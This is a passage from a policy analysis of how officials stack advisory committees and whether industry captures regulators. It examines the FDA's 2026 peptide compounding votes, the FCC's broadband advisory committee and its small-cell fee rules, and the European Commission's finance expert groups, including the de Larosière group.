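| Semax | 8 | 5 | 1 | Still in favour, 7–6 |
| Emideltide | 6 | 7 | 1 | In favour, 7–6 |

The epitalon count may be wrong, since it totals only twelve votes while the other two counts that day each total fourteen. Four of the six recommendations would have been ties if one supporter had voted no.

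### Did the new members decide the result?

The contrast with earlier panels is weak evidence by itself, because more than the membership had changed. The committee was judging different substances, and the black market had grown since 2023, which gave members a new reason to let pharmacies supply peptides. Atta (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the FDA's Peptide Reversal*, also reports that Kennedy announced plans in February to make about 14 of 19 restricted peptides available for compounding again. A panel of professors might have felt pressure from that announcement too.

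Comparing members at the same meeting gives better evidence, because they heard the same presentations and answered the same questions in the same political climate. Semuels reports that the votes for BPC-157 came largely from members who represented or advised telehealth companies. Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.’s peptide push narrowly gains backing from FDA advisers*, reports that members with academic backgrounds mostly voted no. Neither the new political setting nor the growth of the market can explain that split.

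A recount like those in the earlier voting studies could change the result of the BPC-157 vote. Six of the eight recent appointees ran clinics that offered peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026). Without those six, the vote would have been a 4–4 tie if four of them voted yes and two no, or a 2–6 defeat if all six voted yes. In Lurie's 76 drug meetings, by contrast, removing everyone with a financial tie never changed the majority's verdict.

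The appointments therefore probably produced the recommendation. A more academic panel would have had to go against the advice of the agency's scientists to support peptides, and Atta reports that the committee had rarely, if ever, gone against a written staff recommendation.

It is harder to say why the new members voted as they did. A doctor who sells peptides may support them to protect the business, or may have entered the business out of a sincere belief in them, and either motive could produce the same vote. The difference matters for conflict-of-interest rules, which target financial interests, but much less for stacking, because an official who wants a favourable vote only needs to predict how a candidate will vote.

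The members who voted yes did offer a serious argument. Haleem Mohammed, who runs peptide clinics in Florida, said that a no vote would push patients towards the grey market, where nobody checks what is in the vial. He was comparing a pharmacy's product with an unregulated one, whereas the FDA's reviewers asked whether there was good evidence for each peptide and whether approved treatments already existed. His argument works if most pharmacy customers would otherwise inject something worse, but not if legal supply mainly attracts new users. That is a real possibility because, as Perrone notes, observers expected telehealth companies to increase their marketing if the FDA followed the advice.

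The vote on emideltide shows that the panel did not approve drugs automatically. Emideltide received six yes votes and Semax eight on the same day, so some members evidently distinguished between them. ABC News reports that the panel cited especially weak evidence for emideltide. The studies were one case report and two small trials without control groups, and they gave the drug intravenously rather than under the skin. Yet FDA staff had found even less human evidence for TB-500 and KPV, which both passed, so the majority was not voting simply on the amount of human data.

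### Stacking and industry capture

The evidence for stacking is strong. Kennedy had called himself a "big fan" of peptides and had announced the policy he wanted before the committee met. His department then oversaw a panel on which people who sold or promoted peptides had replaced much of the academic membership. No official is known to have stated this purpose in a memo, so the case rests on the sequence of events and on how predictable the appointees' views were.

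The committee's membership is partly defensible, because Congress requires it to include pharmacists and physicians with experience of compounding, alongside representatives of pharmacy boards, a drug standards body, and patient and public health groups. Some members with a commercial interest are therefore included by design. But people can have experience of compounding without owning a business that sells the products under review, and the law does not require those who own such businesses to hold enough seats to decide a vote. ArentFox Schiff's *The (Pep)Tides Turn*, a law firm's commentary, describes a 14-member committee with eight recent appointees. The six clinic operators alone would hold 43 per cent of the seats.

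It is less clear that industry has captured the regulator. Peptide businesses stood to gain, and they lobbied. Hims & Hers, a telehealth company, and Noom, a weight-management company, both argued for access before the vote. Policy has moved in their direction since 2023, but evidence that their efforts caused the move is missing. Kennedy may have chosen the appointees because the industry asked for them, or because he already shared its views and needed votes. Only the first would count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's proposed test, though the panel would have the same members either way. A later secretary could also reverse the policy shift.

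The financial conflict-of-interest rules have a standing exemption for matters that affect a whole class of firms, which might cover a member who is only an employee of a compounding business. A member who owns a clinic would ordinarily need a waiver to vote, unless the FDA judged the effect on the clinic too remote to count.

The Partnership for Safe Medicines, a group that campaigns against counterfeit and unsafe drugs, filed a petition on 16 October asking the FDA not to allow compounding with any of the seven peptides (Partnership for Safe Medicines, *PSM files Citizen Petition with FDA to stop unsafe compounding*, 2026). The group also argues in the petition that officials broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act and the Ethics in Government Act when they formed the new committee (Steinzor, *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*, 2026). The claim under the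 Federal Advisory Committee Act resembles the challenge to Kennedy's vaccine committee.

### What the government did with the vote

The FDA has not added the peptides to the list. That would require a formal rule, which Atta says can take 12 to 24 months. On 28 October, Kennedy's department filed a notice that it did not intend, while the FDA works on the rule, to take enforcement action against licensed pharmacies and doctors who compound the six peptides the committee had backed.

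Kennedy signed the notice, which came from the secretary's office, whereas the FDA itself had issued the existing policy on other ingredients awaiting review. Steinzor says this matters because the FDA's career scientists had recommended against all six ingredients. The department attached conditions, including patient-specific prescriptions, traceable ingredients, quality testing and safety reporting. It also reserved the right to revisit the policy if a safety problem appears.

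HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) cites the committee's meetings, together with data on use, as evidence of "significant interest" in compounding these peptides, which could be shown without a scientific committee. It does not cite them as evidence that the peptides work or are safe.

It is also unclear how much the vote affected the policy. Kennedy had wanted wider access since at least February, and a decision not to enforce the law requires no committee vote, so he might have issued the same policy anyway. But the department left out emideltide, the one peptide the panel rejected, which suggests that the recommendations at least limited which peptides the policy covered. If so, one more yes vote might have given patients access to a seventh peptide.

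### Deciding whether to ask, and what

The FDA can usually choose whether to consult a committee about a new drug, and it has done so less and less. Daval and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2023, counted 50 meetings of its human drug committees in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. The pandemic may account for part of the drop. In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from panels that vote on individual drugs. Fewer meetings may help companies with weak applications avoid public scrutiny and those with strong ones avoid delay, though they do not favour industry in every case.

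For compounding, by contrast, the law generally requires the government to consult the committee before it issues a rule adding an ingredient to the list. Officials who wanted peptides listed could not skip the meeting, which gave them more reason to care who sat on the committee. This may be why the fight over peptides centred on appointments, while disputes about new drugs often concern whether the FDA should have called a meeting.

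Officials also control the timetable. In its April notice of the peptide meeting, the FDA said the committee would receive only public comments that arrived by 9 July. The agency published the list of participants on 29 June, which left ten days to submit a written objection to a member that the committee would read.

The wording of a question can matter as much as its timing. The committee considered BPC-157 for ulcerative colitis and MOTS-c for obesity and osteoporosis because those were the proposed medical uses. Many customers want peptides for muscle growth, injuries or general wellness. Asking about those uses would have drawn attention to how people would use the drugs once pharmacies could supply them.

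Career staff and political appointees can use these powers for opposite ends. At the July meeting, the scientists wrote the briefing papers and advised against every peptide, but the appointees had enough votes to prevail. Controlling what a committee reads has little effect if someone else has picked members who already disagree with it.

### Aducanumab and the freedom to ignore a vote

The best-known case of rejected advice concerns aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two nearly identical trials in 2019 after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose declined more slowly in one trial, Study 302, but not in the other, Study 301.

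In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether Study 302, viewed "without regard for Study 301", provided strong evidence that the drug worked. With this wording, the FDA told members to set aside the less favourable of the two trials. Even so, eight voted no, one voted yes and two were uncertain.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, on the grounds that the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to benefit patients. The agency had not asked the committee whether plaque removal could justify approval. Three members resigned in protest, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

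The committee showed its independence by resisting a leading question, but the FDA then approved the drug on grounds the members had not voted on. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close work with Biogen during the review. If Biogen gained undue influence, it did so through direct contact with officials, not through the advisers. Still, the public vote made the disagreement visible, and without it the approval would have attracted far less scrutiny.

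Such open conflict is uncommon. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions matched 88 per cent of the committee votes they examined from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved new drugs after 97 per cent of favourable votes but withheld approval after only 67 per cent of unfavourable ones. Part of this gap may exist because some companies returned with better data. Even so, a favourable vote predicts the outcome much more reliably than an unfavourable one, so anyone who wants a product approved has good reason to care who votes.

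### Changes to the system since 2025

In April 2025 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that the agency would stop employees of regulated companies from serving on its committees wherever the law allowed. He presented this as a way to reduce industry influence, but the industry representatives the policy targeted could not vote on drug committees. Fifteen months later, committee members who ran peptide clinics voted on peptides. The 2025 policy focused on the most visible form of industry presence and did little about members who sit as individual experts while running a business in the field.

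Makary also began holding expert panels outside the committee system. The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that give collective advice, so an agency can argue that the Act does not apply when invited speakers offer their own opinions and take no vote. In July 2025 the FDA held such panels on hormone treatment for menopause and on antidepressants in pregnancy. Most speakers at the hormone event favoured softer warnings, and that November the agency said it would remove the most prominent ones. Many specialists had long criticised those warnings, so the decision may have been right. But the format let officials pick speakers without meeting the Act's balance requirement or risking an embarrassing vote.

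On 30 September 2026 the FDA, now under an acting commissioner, announced a nationwide search for voting scientific members and consumer representatives. Candidates in fields from cancer to medical devices can apply through a single portal. An open call could bring in qualified people whom officials would not have thought of, but it does not limit whom officials then choose. The search may also do little to change the compounding committee, whose roster page lists no vacancies. That committee is due to consider five more peptides in February.

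## The US telecom regulator's broadband committee

On 31 January 2017, at his first open meeting as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), Ajit Pai announced a Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee. Unlike the clinic owners on the compounding committee, most of its members openly represented companies or trade associations. Two city officials quit in early 2018, complaining that the process served the telecoms industry. That September, the FCC limited what cities can charge for small wireless antennas. Pai had chosen his direction before the committee met, and its members never agreed on any advice about fees, so the rule doesn't show that companies used the committee to get what they wanted.

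### What cities and carriers were fighting over

Wireless companies were preparing to build 5G networks, which need many small cells. These are antennas, often no larger than a small backpack, mounted on street lights, utility poles and buildings. Cities own much of this property or control access to it, so a company needs a permit and usually pays an application fee and a yearly charge. The companies wanted lower fees and short deadlines for decisions, while cities wanted to cover the cost of maintaining the property, keep bulky equipment off the pavements, and bargain for service in neighbourhoods that companies might otherwise skip.

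Small-cell fees involved enough money for carriers and cities to fight over. Blair Levin, a former FCC official, wrote in a Brookings essay that Lincoln, Nebraska, offered carriers an annual fee of $95 per small cell if they would commit to building rural broadband. The carriers said they couldn't, and the city ended up charging $1,995. For a thousand small cells, the difference is $1.9 million a year.

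The FCC asked the committee how to speed up the spread of high-speed internet "by reducing and/or removing regulatory barriers to infrastructure investment". It suggested that members draft a model code on local permits, zoning and access to public land, propose changes to the rules on utility poles, and identify unreasonable regulatory barriers. These tasks all concerned government rules, but Levin pointed out that companies could also cut costs by sharing networks. The consultancy McKinsey thought sharing might save 40 per cent, far more than the committee's ideas would. Even a perfectly balanced committee would have had to stretch its mandate to discuss network sharing.

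### Who got a seat

In its call for members, the FCC promised a balance of viewpoints and invited local governments to apply, but it gave applicants only fifteen days. It received more than 380 applications and appointed 29 people in April 2017 (FCC, 2017). The Center for Public Integrity (2017), a non-profit newsroom, obtained records showing that the nominees included 64 city and state officials. The FCC initially chose two of them, Mayor Sam Liccardo of San Jose and Kelleigh Cole of the Utah governor's office. It passed over the others, including Gary Carter, who ran a city-owned network in Santa Monica that used revenue from businesses to help connect poorer neighbourhoods.

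Accounts of the committee correctly give it either 29 or 30 members, depending on the date. The thirtieth member was Andy Huckaba, a city councillor from Kansas, whose appointment the FCC announced in *Chairman Pai Announces the Appointment of a New Member of the Broadband* (2017). Local governments never held more than three seats.

| Date | Change | Members | Seats for local government |
|---|---|---|---|
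| April 2017 | First appointments, including Liccardo | 29 | 1 |
| June 2017 | Andy Huckaba of Lenexa, Kansas, joins | 30 | 2 |
| September 2017 | The chair leaves and Larry Hanson of Valdosta, Georgia, joins | 30 | 3 |
| January 2018 | Liccardo resigns | 29 | 2 |
| April 2018 | David Young of Lincoln, Nebraska, joins for the National League of Cities | 30 | 3 |
| July 2018 | A Minnesota state official replaces Cole | 30 | 3 |

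State officials held a couple more seats. In July 2018, the National League of Cities, which represents local governments, counted a total of five state and local members.

Critics usually say that industry held more than three-quarters of the seats. That figure includes trade associations and scholars from free-market think tanks as well as telecoms companies, so it measures how many members were likely to favour looser rules, not how many worked for a carrier. Not every affected industry was well represented. Electric utilities own 65 to 70 per cent of the country's utility poles, according to Levin, but had only two seats.

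Pai replied that the committee was diverse, mostly citing the different kinds of telecoms company on it, and that he could not accommodate everyone. His adviser Nick Degani told members more bluntly that the FCC had not wanted someone from "a municipality that needs a blueprint", because such a person would not be the one to help design it. Degani's argument supports choosing cities with good permitting systems, but it does not justify choosing so few cities.

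One telecoms executive on the committee told the Center for Public Integrity, anonymously, that it was "stacked" towards private enterprise. David Don of Comcast warned colleagues in July 2017 that the groups that felt excluded were the same ones the committee wanted to adopt its model codes. The codes would be voluntary unless the FCC wrote them into its rules, and the committee was poorly placed to persuade cities that distrusted it to adopt them.

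### How members drafted the model codes

Five working groups, all chaired by people from industry, did most of the work. A lawyer for a wireless association led the group writing the code for cities, with Liccardo as vice chair. The general counsel of a company that built fibre networks led the group writing the code for states. By Carter's count, local government had only three of the 24 places on the city-code group. The state-code group had more than 30 participants and no municipal representative, according to Liccardo (2018).

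That absence affected the draft state code, which Liccardo wrote would have ended all municipal control over when, how and whether to accept applications to install equipment. Cities also objected to provisions that restricted municipal broadband and gave the state their power to grant franchises, which let companies run lines along public streets.

Local officials sat on the city-code group, but Shireen Santosham, San Jose's chief innovation officer, said a representative of AT&T rewrote the group's draft over the December holidays. She told Route Fifty (*San José Mayor Quits FCC Broadband Group Citing ‘Predetermined, Industry-Favoring Outcome’*, 2018) that the new version had 800 changes and that members had one week to comment. Liccardo said the result effectively mirrored bills that companies were promoting in state legislatures. Some of the changes may have been trivial, but officials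 with other jobs would still have had to find the important ones.

In April 2018 the committee approved both codes on the understanding that a new group would reconcile them. According to the list in FCC (2018), local officials held three of that group's fifteen places, or 20 per cent, twice their share of the full committee.

The cities did better in the next round. At a meeting on 26 and 27 July, members deleted or postponed much of the state code, including the state franchising system. In *Cities Make Progress on Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee (BDAC) Model Code* (2018), the National League of Cities credited these changes to its allies' arguments at the meeting. The committee adopted the city code, and the League accepted most of it but still planned to publish an alternative. Local officials could evidently win arguments with a tenth of the committee's seats, at least after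 the worst provisions had become public.

At the same meeting, the committee voted on the definition of a "pole". Hanson wanted the city code to cover only poles that were "legally conforming (or otherwise legally constructed)", so that companies could not hang equipment on poles that broke local rules. Chris Nurse of AT&T objected that carriers would have to prove each pole's legal status, perhaps 800,000 times. Broadband Breakfast's *The Pole Attachment Controversy Shadows the Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee* (2018) reports that the chair, Elizabeth Bowles, first counted ten votes for Hanson's wording and nine against. In a later roll call, twelve members voted no, and the amendment failed.

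The League complained that Bowles, who ran an internet provider in Arkansas, had called second votes on several items, which it said no city council would allow. A roll call is an ordinary way to check a count after a one-vote margin. It would be more worrying if Bowles had ordered second votes only when the cities had won, but the League did not allege that. Only five state and local officials sat on the committee, so at least half of Hanson's ten votes in the first count came from other members, and a prediction based on seat share alone would have been wrong.

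### The missing fee data

The League also complained that the FCC had blocked the release of data on what cities charged, reducing months of research to a footnote. The complaint is only partly fair, because a subcommittee under Huckaba had published summary figures, which Light Reading's *New Data on Pole Prices Power 5G Debate* describes. But non-disclosure agreements kept the individual records secret, and the arrangement kept them outside freedom-of-information law. Christopher Yoo, a law professor on the committee, handled the data with student assistants.

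The summary covered 612 wireless attachments. The mean fee was about $506 a year, but the median was about $57 because a minority of very high fees pulled up the mean. The median was $50 in markets with regulated rates and $360 in unregulated ones. Committee participants volunteered the data, so the sample may not be typical. It also includes poles that cities do not own.

Even so, these figures suggest that many companies already paid less than the $270 a year the FCC later chose as its benchmark, and that the dispute was mainly about a smaller number of expensive places. The full records could have shown who charged the high fees, and whether those places had higher costs or offered more in return. Without those records, carriers could cite the average and cities the median. The subcommittee failed to agree on a policy. Carriers wanted fees based on cost, while pole owners wanted market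 prices that could also help pay for internet access in poorer areas.

### Two resignations

Liccardo resigned on 25 January 2018. In his letter to Pai, he praised the working group chairs as cordial and collaborative, but said nine months of work had not produced one proposal that would make access to broadband more equitable. He objected to the late rewrite, to the absence of cities from the state-code group, and to an "industry-heavy makeup" that would make the committee serve telecoms interests. He wrote that the apparent goal was to give companies cheap access to public property without requiring them to serve people who lacked broadband.

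Miguel Gamiño, New York City's chief technology officer, followed on 28 March. He belonged only to the working group on the city code, although press reports called him the second committee member to quit. Gamiño (2018) wrote that he and his alternates had "collectively" spent about 100 hours on calls over eleven months, attended a full-day meeting in Washington, and submitted countless edits. The 100 hours, a total for several people, did not include the time they spent reading and drafting. San Jose's burden was probably heavier. Santosham attended more than 80 meetings for two working groups and spent four to six hours a week on calls, which would come to between 150 and 230 hours over nine months.

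Gamiño blamed the committee's membership and meeting format for recommendations that favoured industry. He acknowledged that staff and members had acted in good faith, but said nobody had tried to add people familiar with city operations to his working group. That is hard to reconcile with the FCC's *Chairman Pai Announces New Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee Vice Chair* (2018), which says David Young, who managed Lincoln's fibre and rights of way, had joined the same group in February. New York declined to name a replacement for Gamiño, who was about to leave his city job anyway.

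Pai replied to Liccardo that the committee and its working groups had brought together 101 participants with a range of perspectives. That number is weak evidence of balance, since the FCC had picked most of the extra participants from the telecoms industry too. AT&T's spokesperson said the committee worked by consensus and adopted nothing without broad support. Members had approved most reports by then, but a handful of votes decided the later fight over poles. Mignon Clyburn, a Democratic commissioner, called the treatment of a big-city mayor "unconscionable".

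### What reached the FCC's 2018 orders

The committee's clearest success was a new rule on utility poles in August 2018. Before a company can hang a new wire, existing users often have to move theirs. Under the old system, each did so in turn, and any of them could hold up the project. Under the new rule, called "one-touch make-ready", the newcomer does all the simple work itself in one visit. The FCC said in *Accelerating Wireline and Wireless Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2018) that it was adopting the committee's recommendation, and it used the committee's definition of simple work.

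The FCC had already circulated a proposal to speed up pole work in spring 2017, largely in response to complaints from Google Fiber, according to DWT's *FCC Proposes Two Items to Expedite Wireline and Wireless Attachments* (2018). The committee therefore probably shaped the details more than the decision to act. Those details were mixed for wireless carriers. On the committee's advice, the FCC left the higher part of the pole, where many 5G antennas go, out of the new system for safety reasons. The new system mainly hurt established companies that could no longer delay a rival's cables. Levin praised this recommendation, although he thought the committee was badly designed.

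In September the FCC took up the dispute that had divided the committee. Its *Accelerating Wireless Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2018) limits cities' fees for small cells to a reasonable approximation of their costs. It presumes that certain fees meet this test, including $270 a year per site and $500 for an application covering up to five small cells. A city can charge more if it can justify its costs. Cities generally have 60 days to decide on a small cell on an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure, and a company can go to court if a city misses the deadline.

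The committee had not recommended those fees. Debbi Goldman, who represented a telecoms workers' union on the city-code group, told the FCC that the group's members had reached no conclusion on fees because they disagreed. Inside Towers' *Muni Input Brushed Aside on Small Cell Siting, Say BDAC Reps* (2018) reports Goldman's complaint that the draft order "ignores our work" in favour of the wireless industry. In the order's opening paragraph, the FCC instead credits ideas from state laws on small cells.

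Those state laws make the committee's influence harder to trace, because legislatures were already considering or passing such bills while the committee was at work. Liccardo and Gamiño said the committee's drafts resembled what industry lobbyists were promoting around the country. The ideas therefore seem to have spread mostly from the states to the committee and the FCC. A federal appeals court largely upheld the FCC's 2018 orders in August 2020.

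### Would the FCC have acted anyway?

The FCC would almost certainly have limited fees even if cities had held half the committee's seats. Pai had outlined a model code in autumn 2016, before he became chairman or had a committee to write one. The FCC then limited fees even though the committee could not agree on them and some of its participants objected. With half the seats, cities might have produced a better model code, or a formal recommendation against federal limits, but the FCC would have had no obligation to follow it. A hostile recommendation would have been embarrassing, which may be one reason Pai appointed so few people likely to write one.

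The case that the committee influenced the FCC is stronger on utility poles than on fees, because the FCC borrowed the committee's definitions and exclusions for its pole rules. The FCC also cited the committee's recommendation for support in the first paragraph of the August order. The rule was easier to defend because the recommendation came from a group that included cable companies, utilities and Google Fiber. The committee gave the FCC no such support on fees, and the resignations from it gave opponents of the September order another argument.

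Pai's belief that local rules were holding back investment is therefore the most likely explanation for both the committee's membership and the FCC's policy. He chose a committee that mostly shared his view, which is good evidence of stacking but weak evidence that industry captured the FCC through the committee. Companies may have shaped Pai's views earlier or influenced the order through direct lobbying, and they supplied much of the evidence for it. The FCC relied on a study by the optical fibre maker Corning, which estimated that the September order would save $2 billion in unnecessary costs and lead to $2.4 billion of extra building, 97 per cent of it in rural and suburban areas.

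The public benefit depends largely on whether companies would spend the savings on building networks. Levin doubted they would, because the FCC did not require them to build anything, and argued that carriers might prefer to pay down debt or buy back shares. He also noted that San Jose and AT&T, after fighting on the committee, reached their own deal in which AT&T contributed to a digital inclusion fund. The FCC could reply that a carrier has to serve San Jose and may pay what the city asks, leaving less money for places with weaker bargaining power. The committee was a good place to weigh these arguments, but its mandate steered it towards reducing the companies' costs.

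### The second committee and its successors

The FCC appointed a new version of the committee, with 32 members, in May 2019. Clark (2019), in *New Broadband Deployment Advisory Commission of FCC Aims to Avoid Pitfalls*, suggested that it might avoid the earlier shortage of local representatives. But he named only three municipal members, the same number as in mid-2018, when the committee was slightly larger. State officials gained more representation than municipal officials did.

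The agenda changed far more than the membership. New working groups covered disaster recovery, job training and investment in low-income communities, the subject Liccardo had accused the first committee of neglecting. By then the FCC had settled the dispute over fees. It also told the low-income group to propose measures "other than the provision of universal service funds", the main federal subsidies for phone and internet access (FCC, 2019).

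More recently, the FCC has kept some advisory committees and dropped others. In June 2025 Brendan Carr, now the chairman, said FCC staff would take over the work of a council that had advised on telephone numbering since 1995, according to Communications Daily's *Carr Won't Recharter North American Numbering Council* (2025). The FCC renewed its Technological Advisory Council, and Carr appointed members to it in July 2026. In January 2026 the FCC also re-chartered a committee that prepares for the next world conference on radio frequencies. Its chair is a lawyer who has represented satellite interests, according to the FCC's *Chairman Carr Appoints George John and Kimberly Baum Chair and Vice Chair* (2026).

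Groups that speak for consumers and local governments have continued too, though on short terms. The FCC renewed its Consumer Advisory Committee for two years in October 2024, and in April 2026 it extended its committee of state, local and tribal officials by only four months, to 18 August. The FCC (2025) has also returned to the subject that divided the broadband committee, proposing further changes to the rules on where companies can put wireless equipment and citing its 2018 small cell order.

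## The European Commission's expert groups on finance

Unlike on the FCC's broadband committee, people who worked for companies often sat on the European Commission's finance expert groups as independent individuals, so official lists understated how many seats the industry held. Campaigners, the European Parliament and the EU's ombudsman have challenged the Commission over those labels since 2009. The financial industry clearly held most of the seats for outsiders in the years around the financial crisis, but there is much less evidence that this changed EU law.

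### What an expert group does

The European Commission drafts almost all EU laws, which the European Parliament and national ministers then amend and adopt. To help with this work, the Commission or one of its departments can set up an expert group, an advisory body that it expects to meet more than once. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation* (2016) allows departments to consult a group when they prepare a proposal, when they draft the detailed acts that follow a law, and when the law takes effect. A group can have the most influence at the first stage, because it may help define the problem before Parliament or the public has seen any text. About 660 groups and 460 sub-groups existed in early 2025, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups*.

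The Commission mostly controls the groups' agendas. A group acts at the Commission's request, or at its chair's request with the Commission's agreement, and Commission officials normally provide the secretariat. The Commission has no duty to respond to the groups' advice, and it does not tell them how it has used it.

Members are usually unpaid. The Commission may pay their travel costs, and the 2016 rules let it pay members appointed in a personal capacity up to €450 a day in exceptional cases. A consumer group that sends an employee receives no payment for that person's time.

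### The 2009 seat count

*A captive Commission* (Haar, Pohl et al., 2009) examined 19 groups that advised the Commission's internal market department on finance. ALTER-EU, a coalition of more than 160 civil society groups, unions, academics and public affairs firms, published it in November 2009. In a press release carried by Friends of the Earth Europe (2009), the coalition counted 229 people from industry and 58 from academia, unions and consumer groups combined, a ratio of about four to one.

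The report's own table gives 45 people, not 58: 22 trade unionists, 12 consumer representatives and 11 academics. The report's claim that industry supplied 84 per cent of non-government members fits the lower figure, since 229/(229 + 45) ≈ 0.84. With 58, the share would be 80 per cent, still a large majority.

The researchers classified members by the kind of organisation they came from, and their percentages exclude 246 officials from governments, central banks and other public bodies. Industry supplied 43 per cent of all 538 members when officials are included. Excluding officials makes sense for measuring which outside interests the Commission hears, but seven of the 19 groups consisted mainly of national officials. The unions' share is also misleading, because 21 of the 22 trade unionists belonged to one group that existed for contact with unions. Without that group, industry's share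 of non-government members rises to 91 per cent.

The count also gives every seat equal weight. The table lists 249 industry seats before subtracting 20, apparently for people who sat on more than one group. Groups on payment systems or on clearing and settlement (the process that completes a trade in shares or bonds) accounted for 202 of the 249. Few people outside the industry know these subjects well. Most of the imbalance was therefore outside the areas that people blamed for the crisis.

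The campaigners had better evidence from some smaller groups that worked on those areas. In 2004, 21 of the 23 members of the Banking Expert Group came from finance. The group saw no reason to question Basel II, an international agreement that let banks use their own models to assess some of their risks, and the EU wrote the agreement into law. A separate group representing users of financial services criticised the bankers' report as the work of a "closed shop", apparently without effect. But central banks and supervisors had negotiated Basel II, so the EU would probably have adopted it whatever the bankers said.

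The evidence of influence is stronger for hedge funds. In 2006 a working group made up entirely of industry representatives advised against new EU legislation. The Commission proposed none until April 2009, after the financial crisis had begun and Parliament, France and Germany had demanded action. Still, a commissioner who already preferred light regulation would have done the same without the group.

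In 2008, an advisory group of 21 people from financial companies warned the Commission that full regulation of credit rating agencies might be counter-productive, but the Commission proposed a law that November. Haar and colleagues thought the proposal weak, and the industry may have helped to weaken it. Even so, a group drawn entirely from the industry failed to prevent regulation once the political pressure was strong enough.

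### The de Larosière group

In October 2008 the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, asked Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, to lead a group on reforming financial supervision. Friends of the Earth Europe's *EU banks on insiders to fix the financial crisis says new report* lists campaigners' objections to each of the group's eight members.

| Member | Tie or record the campaigners cited |
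|---|---|
| Jacques de Larosière | Adviser to BNP Paribas for a decade, until recently; co-chair of Eurofi, a financial lobby group |
| Rainer Masera | Former managing director of a European branch of Lehman Brothers |
| Onno Ruding | Adviser to Citigroup |
| Otmar Issing | Adviser to Goldman Sachs |
| Callum McCarthy | Former head of the UK's financial regulator, which critics blamed over the failed bank Northern Rock |
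| Leszek Balcerowicz | Advocate of deregulation |
| José Pérez Fernández | Worked for a market intelligence company with big banks as clients |
| Lars Nyberg | Career banker, by then deputy head of Sweden's central bank |

The first four had clear past or present ties to large financial firms. The complaints about McCarthy and Balcerowicz concern their record and opinions, which might make their advice worse but are not conflicts of interest. The list also leaves out relevant public service, such as Issing's time as chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB).

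The Commission called the group independent, and its public register of expert groups listed all eight members as "academics". Most had no link to a university, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Commission takes financial advice from "independent" bankers*. The register even listed de Larosière as representing BNP Paribas. A count based on the register's categories would have put the industry's share of seats at zero, although four of the eight members had ties to large financial firms.

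The de Larosière Group also heard mostly from officials and industry. Its list of those who gave oral evidence includes commissioners, central bankers, banking and securities associations, and four large insurers, but no consumer organisation or trade union.

The group reported in February 2009. It proposed a council, chaired by the ECB president, to watch for risks to the whole financial system. It also proposed replacing committees that could only advise with three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities. The new authorities would settle disputes between national supervisors, set binding standards, and license and supervise credit rating agencies. In exceptional circumstances, they could temporarily take over the duties of a failing national supervisor.

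### Did the proposals favour the banks?

These proposals seem to be only limited evidence against capture. A group working for the banks would be unlikely to recommend stronger supervisors, and this group also criticised earlier rules for relying too much on banks' own risk management. But the Commission had already asked for stronger European supervision in the group's mandate. When the Commission announced the first meeting, Barroso described "an obvious mismatch" between international markets and largely national supervision, according to Mondo Visione's *High Level Expert Group On EU Financial Supervision To Hold First Meeting* (2008). Because the group recommended broadly what the Commission had asked for, its proposals are little guide to what its members would have proposed if left to themselves.

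Large banks also stood to gain from a more streamlined system, because a bank that operates in ten countries may have to satisfy ten supervisors. The group estimated that such a system could save large cross-border firms at least several million euros each a year. More supervision at European level was therefore compatible with the interests of the firms that had employed or paid some of the group's members.

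However, the group rejected letting the ECB supervise those banks directly, even though this option might have simplified their supervision most. Members who only wanted to cut costs for big banks would have had good reason to support it in 2009. The group argued that supervision could compromise the ECB's independence, and that the EU treaty did not let the ECB supervise insurers. The EU nevertheless gave the ECB direct supervision of the largest eurozone banks in 2014.

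Groups without a stake in banking also supported stronger European supervision. AK EUROPA's *High level group experts financial crisis*, a commentary from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, calls the old system of national supervision unacceptable for banks that operate across Europe. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, generally endorsed the recommendations but wanted stricter rules on risks that banks keep off their balance sheets, according to its *de Larosière Report*. This support makes it hard to argue that the new authorities moved policy away from the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss's test requires for a finding of capture.

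The group may have served the industry more through what it left out. Haar and colleagues complained that it proposed better internal controls at banks without asking whether banks should assess their own risks at all. A consumer advocate or an academic critic of Basel II might have forced that discussion. But members from central banks could also have overlooked the question, so its omission does not show that the industry was responsible.

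### Barnier's promise and the argument over numbers

In November 2010 Michel Barnier, then the commissioner responsible for financial regulation, promised to end the industry's domination of the expert groups, according to EUobserver's *Barnier to end domination of bank lobby in EU advisory groups* (2010). Campaigners wanted the Commission to change how it described the lobbyists in the groups, as well as how many there were. ALTER-EU complained to Barnier that eight groups included 191 lobbyists whom the Commission presented as neutral experts.

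The Group of Experts on Banking Issues, where industry held 39 of the 51 seats, was one of the groups with members serving in a personal capacity. Myriam Vander Stichele, a researcher at a non-profit foundation, was one of its few members from outside the industry. Vander Stichele (2014), in *investigation into Commission's expert groups*, told the ombudsman that members always gave presentations as representatives of a bank or other financial firm, never in a personal capacity. To test the system, Vander Stichele did not sign the personal-capacity form, and received only one reminder. This is one member's account, but it suggests that the Commission did little to ensure that members acted in a personal capacity.

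By December 2011, Barnier's department said it had largely rebalanced its groups. Officials invited Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposed industry-dominated committees, to discuss its criticism. They conceded that banks had captured regulation in the past, according to the group's *DG Internal Market's expert groups* (2011). This account is second-hand, but officials had little reason to concede the point unless they believed it.

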